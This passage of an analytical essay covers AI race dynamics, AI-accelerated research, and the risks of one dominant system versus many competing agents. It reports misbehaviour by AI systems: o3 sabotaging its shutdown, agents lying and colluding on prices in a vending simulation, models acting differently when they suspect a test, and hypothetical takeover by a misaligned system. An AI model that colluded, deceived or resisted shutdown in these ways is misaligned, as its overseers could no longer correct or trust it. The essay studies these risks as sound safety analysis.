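| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
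| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private questions suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers train these models on material similar to the tests. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap had grown to 93 days by December only because 29 more days had passed.

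Mozilla's figures fit the formula for a copying delay. If the length of tasks that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, a delay of 4.4 months means they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates lasted, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Interconnects describes them as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

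So far, no developer has a runaway lead among released models. But every developer also has unreleased models, and outsiders can't measure the gaps between those. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's internal models raises one estimate of how much AI progress has sped up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors.

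Small gaps between developers today are also weak evidence that no runaway lead has begun. In the example above, the leader is 4.4 times ahead after two years but only 31% ahead after three months, which an observer could easily mistake for an ordinary lead.

### Research done by AI

Figures on how much AI speeds up research could give an earlier warning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for research tasks that its agents completed without human help:

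| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for customers.

The 46% success rate doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does, because researchers probably don't ask agents to do work they expect them to fail at, and in August high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). It reported in September that its agents ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every human working day. But it also warned that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time, which is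 another instance of Amdahl's law.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Based on benchmark scores, the best models of early September were estimated to have 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate for real work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

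Agents that are reliable only on short tasks might still speed up research a lot, because laboratories have so many of them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

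Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions are weak evidence about leads, since they suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows useful things its rivals don't.

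A developer that speeds up widens its lead only if its rivals speed up less. If Anthropic's doubling time fell from eight months to four while its rivals' stayed at eight, its lead would double every eight months. METR's estimate of the acceleration drops to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Those developers may have sped up less, or the estimate may be lower only because the comparison leaves out their unreleased models.

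OpenAI's figures show that at least one rival is also getting more research out of its agents. Released models help everyone's research, as Hanson said of better software. So a developer can gain an advantage only by keeping stronger models to itself or by having enough chips to run far more copies than its rivals.

### Practice outside the data centre

Even a developer that had automated all its AI research might not pull ahead in everything. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have nothing for them to practise most jobs on. The internet has an enormous amount of finished code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

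Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help, because no method can learn from data that don't exist. Simulations wouldn't help much either. Researchers in an isolated data centre could check their progress only against tests, and a model can learn to pass a test without getting better at the job. On one popular programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until somebody offers it to them.

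Reed, like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, relies on Hayek, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can gather local knowledge and send it to the centre. Reed thinks much of this knowledge doesn't exist until people make their choices, so a developer has to take part in the economy to get it. They may be describing different cases. A supermarket's sales records already exist and are easy to collect, but they reveal little about a product nobody has sold before.

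Some recent evidence supports Reed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met its standard for an employee. But models also improve quickly at things that Reed's argument suggests should be hard. Reed says that Claude isn't very good at the board game Dominion, even though people have written plenty of strategy advice for it. Mantell and Stewart report that on Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, the best models went in six months from struggling to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The models may have had a chance to practise, since a computer game is easy to run in a data centre, but many other tasks are also easy to run there.

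A developer could therefore get very far ahead in software, mathematics and computer security, all important fields, through work done entirely in its own data centre. For medicine, sales or management, it would need other people's data. That need makes a secret lead in every field less likely, but it favours whichever developer has the most customers willing to share what they know. Reed thinks that companies with unusual data have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI developers may respond by taking over whole industries one at a time. A hospital group could make such a takeover harder by licensing its records to several developers instead of one.

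## What each outcome would mean for catastrophic risk

A developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals would hold a great deal of power, and so might its AI. Close competition among many developers would make this concentration of power less likely but would bring other dangers. Either situation could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a world war or worse, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The dangers depend on the answers to the four questions about breadth, model count, control and ownership.

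| Question | Danger if AI is general or unified | Danger if AI is narrow or divided |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One system can carry out every step of a harmful plan | Systems that are harmless alone become dangerous together |
| Model count | Every copy has the same flaw | Somebody has to find and fix many different flaws |
| Control | Nothing opposes a bad goal | Systems fight, collude or set off chain reactions |
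| Ownership | The owner can dominate everyone else | Rivals cut corners, and nobody is clearly responsible |

### One flaw everywhere

Suppose training has left a widely used model with a slight tendency to report success when a job has failed. In one office this is a nuisance. If the same model helps to run power stations, hospitals and the software that monitors them, false reports appear everywhere at once and there is no independent system to detect them.

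A worse flaw would be a goal that conflicts with what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that has motivated much of the research on AI catastrophe. A misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) behaves well for a while, then acts abruptly to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This scenario is much less plausible if rivals stay only a few months behind.

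An obedient system could be just as dangerous if its owner were ruthless, and making it more obedient would only help that owner. To prevent power from becoming so concentrated, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for one owner to take over, but it would also give more people the means to do harm.

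The great advantage of a single system is that its developer can test and correct it in one place. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the developer of an individual AGI could measure its abilities, examine its goals and add safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a small example, in which the company released that model with separate AI systems that look for possible misuse in requests about computer security, biology or chemistry. An older model answers the requests they flag. Anthropic could make this change for all the model's general users, which it couldn't have done for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. But central correction works only if the developer finds the flaw while it can still fix it.

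### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest classification of the dangers of having many AI systems. It distinguishes three kinds of failure, according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it. The researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they were to move left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the extra training failed in only 2.
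- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse for all of them than some alternative. In a 2024 study by Rivera and others, language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when peaceful alternatives were available.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people want them to compete. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised profit margins by 28%.

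The driving experiment gives a small reason to worry about specialised systems, because the models had few problems until the researchers specialised them. But the researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, so although the experiment shows that such failures can happen, it doesn't measure how common they are.

Groups of AI systems can also fail when no system's goals are the main problem. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs had contributed to the crash but hadn't caused it. Hammond and colleagues use the crash to illustrate feedback loops, in which each program's response triggers responses from the others, faster than people can intervene. These loops are one of their seven "risk factors", which also include private information, weak security and abilities that only the group has.

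After such a failure it may be impossible to say who was responsible, because the harm may come from a long chain of decisions by agents with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands". Making every agent do what its owner wants wouldn't solve the problem, since the owners' interests conflict.

None of these cases was a catastrophe, and Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose small-scale examples. The military simulation comes closest, but it used models now more than two years old and no real weapons. There is good evidence that groups of agents can fail in these ways, but the claim that such failures could threaten civilisation still rests mostly on argument about what would happen if the same agents ran armies, power grids and banks.

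### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger, in which people lose control of their own societies although no AI ever seizes power. A person can buy a cup of coffee because a great many strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it. They do so because the customer has money, which comes mainly from work. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because neither can function without human labour. The argument then goes as follows:

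1. AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every job.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't.
3. Workers lose their wages and their bargaining power, so they have less influence as customers and as citizens.
4. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

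People might not feel poor while this was happening. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If the economy grew tenfold and consumers' spending only doubled, their share would fall to 14%. They would be richer than ever, but most of the economy would be producing things for someone or something other than consumers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

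*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and notes that it has no single defining event, so there might never be an obvious moment to resist. The bounded, obedient services that Drexler recommends wouldn't prevent it, because each could do exactly what its client asked and things could still get worse for most people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which covers Drexler's report, describes the worry that AI services will be better at measurable tasks, such as maximising clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as acting responsibly.

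Competition drives the process, so the danger arises mainly when ownership is divided. A single owner of all advanced AI wouldn't face that competition, but it also wouldn't need anyone else's labour, and everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. That is a fair objection to any confident timetable, but the mechanism depends only on AI eventually replacing most workers. A long interruption would, however, give governments more time to find people another source of income and influence.

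### Can AI systems keep one another honest?

Drexler thinks that a group of AI systems can be trustworthy even if none of its members is. In the drug company described earlier, a planning system that tried to hide a defect in its molecule would have to get past several critics. If the critics had different training, were rewarded for finding faults and couldn't confer, one honest critic could expose the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table below applies that list to a case Drexler doesn't discuss there.

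| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | A thousand copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Many, but they tend to act alike |
| Some of them are enough | One refusal spoils the plan | Depends on the job |
| They have similar histories and goals | Their histories and goals differ | Same training, though instructions can differ |
| Any of them can communicate | Communication is limited | Depends on the operator |
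| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes one decision and sees little | Depends on the length of the job |
| They all know these facts | They don't | Same background knowledge |

Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions in the middle column. Competing proposals produce better plans, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a system with fewer connections is easier to manage. He concludes that safety is possible before anyone can guarantee that a single very capable AI will behave well.

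The usual objection is that systems much cleverer than people would see that they could all gain by cooperating at our expense, whatever roles we had given them. A defender of Drexler can answer that systems with different goals have no special reason to side with one another, and that some might do better by siding with us. But different goals aren't always opposed, so some bargains could benefit every system and harm people. Neither side can prove its case in general, and experiments on today's models can't settle what much cleverer ones would do.

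The experiments show that Drexler's conditions matter. In tests on five models, *More than Independent* (2026) found that copies of the same model colluded 17% of the time in groups of 2 and 56% of the time in groups of 128. The rate in groups of 128 ranged from 13% to 93%, depending on the model. Drexler's point that larger numbers make collusion harder applies when every member has to take part. If a few are enough, a bigger group gives collusion more chances. *When Agents Collude* (2026) found that all seven models it tested took misaligned actions more often when coordinating with other agents than when working alone. Researchers designed the situations in both studies to study bad behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

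*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation closer to ordinary use, in which agents each ran a competing vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agents used 13 leading models and were told to make a profit, with no guidance about honesty or collusion. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6% contained lies, manipulation, threats or attempts to collude, and most of these were lies. In one email, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices, including $3.00 for water, to an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, even though the models had different developers and the agents were competing for the same customers. Li and colleagues also cite work by Keppo and others, who found that collusion between pricing agents weakens when the agents differ as much as they typically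 do in real markets. Diversity therefore seems to reduce collusion, but it doesn't prevent every attempt.

Drexler's argument depends on the systems having different flaws as well as different goals. If two auditors overlook the same fraud, it succeeds even though they haven't conspired. If any model has a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw, there is a 10% chance that ten copies of one model all have it. With ten models whose flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 65%, but the chance that all ten are flawed falls to one in ten billion.

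| What a disaster requires | Ten copies of one model | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flawed system | 10% | 65% |
| More than half of them flawed | 10% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| All ten flawed | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Diversity is much safer if sound systems can contain a flawed one, and much more dangerous if a single flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe. One good auditor can catch a false entry in a company's accounts, but one laboratory might be able to release a lethal virus before anyone else could react. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler hopes that AI will make it possible to build defences quickly, and on such a scale that attacks become pointless. If he is right, sound systems could contain more of these dangers, but nobody has shown that defence can win against every kind of weapon.

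The right-hand column is also too optimistic about real models, since even those from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### The risks of many copies

Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents. This could have the dangers of both outcomes. A hidden flaw in a model would be in every copy, as in a unitary system, and copies working for rival owners could still conflict.

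Similarity between agents can make group failures worse. If thousands of trading agents run on one model and read the same news, they may all decide to sell in the same minute. Hammond and colleagues warn that such crashes could be much worse if a handful of models underlie many seemingly different agents. Copies of the same model are also bad at auditing each other.

Copies of one model do have some advantages. A developer that runs them all can repair them all at once, and agents with the same training may avoid accidents more easily, as the GPT-3.5 models did before they learned different driving rules. Many copies are more dangerous than many different models if the most likely disaster is a shared flaw, and less dangerous if it is a failure to coordinate.

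### What people propose to do

People who expect one dominant system concentrate on aligning it. In the most common method, people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to score well with that program. This has made today's models useful to the public, but it hasn't made them reliable. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in most runs of one experiment, and the agents in the vending-machine simulation lied without being told to. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some models behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. Nobody can yet test the method on a system far more capable than its testers.

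Tomašev and colleagues, who think general capability may first appear in a network of agents, propose rules for the markets where those agents trade. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky job, it would have to leave a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because that makes the database worse for everyone. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became abnormal. The market would connect to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels.

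These rules are one of four layers of protection. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation such as legal liability and insurance. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four if the misses were unrelated, but one in ten would if every layer missed the same events. So this proposal also needs the layers to fail independently, as Tomašev and colleagues recognise. They also warn that safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They still want every agent to be individually aligned, so their proposal adds to the work on single models instead of replacing it.

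The best experimental evidence for enforced rules comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, pairs of language models ran competing firms in a simulated market, where the firms could make more money by dividing the products between them. The experiment had 90 runs under each of three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Runs with severe collusion |
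|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| A written ban in the models' instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Published rules with automatic penalties | 5.6% |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that agents respond to consequences more than to prohibitions. But each market had only two firms, and the enforcement program could monitor what both sold. Real markets have thousands of participants, some hidden. Circuit breakers have a longer record in finance, where exchanges briefly halted trading during the 2010 crash.

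Evans and colleagues want AI to have something like a constitution, in which "power must check power". A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for discrimination, while a court's AI might examine whether the government's own risk assessments were constitutional. Without such checks, they argue, a financial regulator would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-assisted trading platforms. Dividing power has a long but mixed record among humans, and Evans and colleagues report no test of it with AI. The proposal would also lose much of its value if the department, the company and the court all rented the same model, because they would then share the same blind spots despite being legally separate.

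Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of these dangers to address with any of the three approaches. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough. Institutions have answered to people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. An AI constitution would have to keep governments answerable to citizens they no longer needed.
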